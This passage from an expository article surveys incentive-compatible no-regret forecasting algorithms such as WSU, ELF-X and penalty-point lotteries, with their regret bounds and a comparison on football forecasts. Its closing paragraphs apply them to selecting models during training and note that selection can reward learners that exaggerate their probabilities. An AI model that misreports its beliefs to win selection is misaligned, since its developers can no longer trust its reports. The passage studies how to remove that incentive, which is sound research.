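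Researchers judge these algorithms by their regret, the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single forecaster in hindsight. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per question shrinks to zero as the number of questions grows. If forecasters misreport, low regret against their reports may mean little, so the useful comparison is with the loss that the best forecaster's true beliefs would have produced.

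The multiplicative weights update, a standard method, multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss, then divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) show that this division can reward misreporting, even with the Brier loss. In a case like theirs, one forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance, 99 others report 0%, and all start with equal weights. If η is 0.5 and the event happens, the others lose half their weight, so any given weight for the first forecaster becomes about twice the share it would be if the event didn't happen. A small loss is therefore more valuable when the event happens, and the first forecaster maximizes its expected share by reporting about 66%. With η at 0.1, the best report is about 53%.

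Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, also explain that the total weight can differ between outcomes, which skews the incentive.

Freeman and colleagues remove the division. Their update, Weighted-Score Update (WSU), is

new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (own loss − average loss)]

where the average counts each forecaster in proportion to its weight. The weights still add up to 1, because the gains and losses relative to the average cancel. A forecaster with weight w also affects the average, so one extra unit of its own loss lowers its new weight by ηw(1 − w). This amount is the same whether or not the event happens, so honest reporting gives the highest expected weight.

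With T questions and n forecasters, WSU's regret is at most 2√(T ln n) for a suitable η. For 10,000 questions and ten forecasters, that is about 304, or 0.03 per question. No method can guarantee slower growth in regret for bounded losses in general, even when forecasters are always honest. For the Brier loss, however, a method called Hedge can keep regret below a bound that depends on the number of forecasters but not on the number of questions. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a method that keeps honest reporting optimal can match that.

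They compared the methods on forecasts of American football games from a public contest on the website FiveThirtyEight. WSU did almost exactly as well as multiplicative weights, and both did worse than Hedge. All the methods used the same reports, which people had made for a different contest, so the comparison measures how much performance is lost by using the honest update, but not how much the reports would improve if forecasters were rewarded for honesty.

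If the evaluator consults only one forecaster per question, it learns nothing about how the others would have done. The version of WSU for this setting has a regret bound that grows as T^(2/3) over T questions, compared with √T for the best methods when forecasters are honest. Over a million questions, ignoring constants, the bounds are 10,000 and 1,000. Mortazavi and colleagues proved that this algorithm can't do better in the worst case. But Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, found that a small correction to its loss estimates reduces the growth to about √T, so keeping honest reporting optimal adds little regret here when forecasters care only about the next question.

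### Forecasters who plan ahead

WSU makes honesty best for a forecaster who wants the largest weight on the next question, but one who looks further ahead may have a reason to hedge. With two forecasters, each update changes a forecaster's weight w by an amount proportional to w(1 − w), so outscoring the rival changes the weights most when they are equal and less as either forecaster comes to dominate. A forecaster who expects to beat the rival on later questions therefore gains slightly by reporting closer to the rival now, which keeps the weights steady. In the examples that Freeman and colleagues found, the gain from planning ahead was negligible.

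For forecasters who plan further ahead, they proposed ELF-X, which chooses a forecaster for each new question by running I-ELF on all the past ones. They proved that ELF-X keeps these forecasters honest, but did not prove that it has no regret. On the football data it did worse than WSU, particularly with many forecasters.

Frongillo and colleagues gave the first no-regret guarantee for planners. They use the exponential rule with small steps and bound the regret against true beliefs by 2√(10T ln n). For 10,000 questions and ten forecasters, the bound is about 960, or 0.096 per question, and forecasters have no reason to move their reports more than two percentage points from their beliefs. The misreporting that Freeman and colleagues found in a similar method is still possible, but the small steps limit its size.

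*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) achieved exact honesty by adapting the lotteries to assign penalty points. For each past question, the rule draws one forecaster at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. It then follows the forecaster with the fewest points, and redraws all the lotteries before the next question. A lower expected loss always means fewer expected penalty points, for any future question the forecaster cares about.

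The regret of this rule grows no faster than √(Tn) × log T. If forecasters were always honest, the bound could be √(T log n). With 100 forecasters, the change from √(log n) to √n alone makes the bound nearly five times larger. The bound is larger because the rule uses only one forecaster's loss per question. Komiyama and colleagues think a better proof could remove the log T factor. They suspect that no rule that keeps honest reporting exactly optimal can improve on √(Tn), but they haven't proved it.

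### What each guarantee requires

| Rule | Whom it keeps honest | What it assumes about questions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF on one question, or one picked at random | Anyone who wants to win | Nothing | The best forecaster's chance is at most 2/n |
| One lottery per question | Anyone who wants to win | Belief independence | Needs about n log n questions |
| WSU | Those who care about the next question | Nothing | Regret up to 2√(T ln n) |
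| Exponential rule with small steps | Planners, approximately | Independent questions, and beliefs that rivals' reports don't change | Regret up to 2√(10T ln n) |
| Penalty-point lotteries | Planners, exactly | Belief independence | Regret of order √(Tn) × log T |

Independence is a strong assumption for real forecasts. Questions about inflation, interest rates and unemployment have outcomes that are related because they arise in the same economy. A forecaster who is unsure how good a rival is will also learn something about the rival's later reports from the earlier ones.

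No deterministic contest can make honesty strictly best, but that doesn't always justify a lottery. When two forecasters are closely matched and the contest is long, picking the higher score makes them report almost honestly and identifies the better one far sooner than a lottery would. A lottery is more useful when there are few questions, many contestants compete for one prize, or an agent knows it is far ahead or behind.

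The evaluator also has to abide by the draw. A developer who runs a lottery and then keeps the top-scoring model anyway restores the old incentive. Witkowski and colleagues point out that their rules for awarding the prize don't restrict how an organizer combines the reports, so the organizer can still rely most on the best scorers, even if one of them loses the draw. This keeps reports honest only if the forecasters care about the prize and not about whose forecasts the organizer uses.

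Proofs, simulations and the football data support these rules, but none of these papers tests its rule by selecting models during training. The calculations suggest that keeping honest reporting optimal could make selection much slower. Suppose a system chose every member of its next generation by an ELF lottery, based on average scores over 25 questions with true probabilities of 80%. A rare learner that reported 80% among learners that reported 50% would leave 1.09 copies per round on average, so its numbers would take about eight rounds to double. Under population-based training (PBT), they would double in about one round.

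Among honest learners, one that reported 86% would leave only 0.4% fewer copies than the others. In a population smaller than a few hundred, chance would outweigh that difference. The lottery would therefore stop selection from favouring exaggeration, but each learner would still have to learn honest reporting through its own training.
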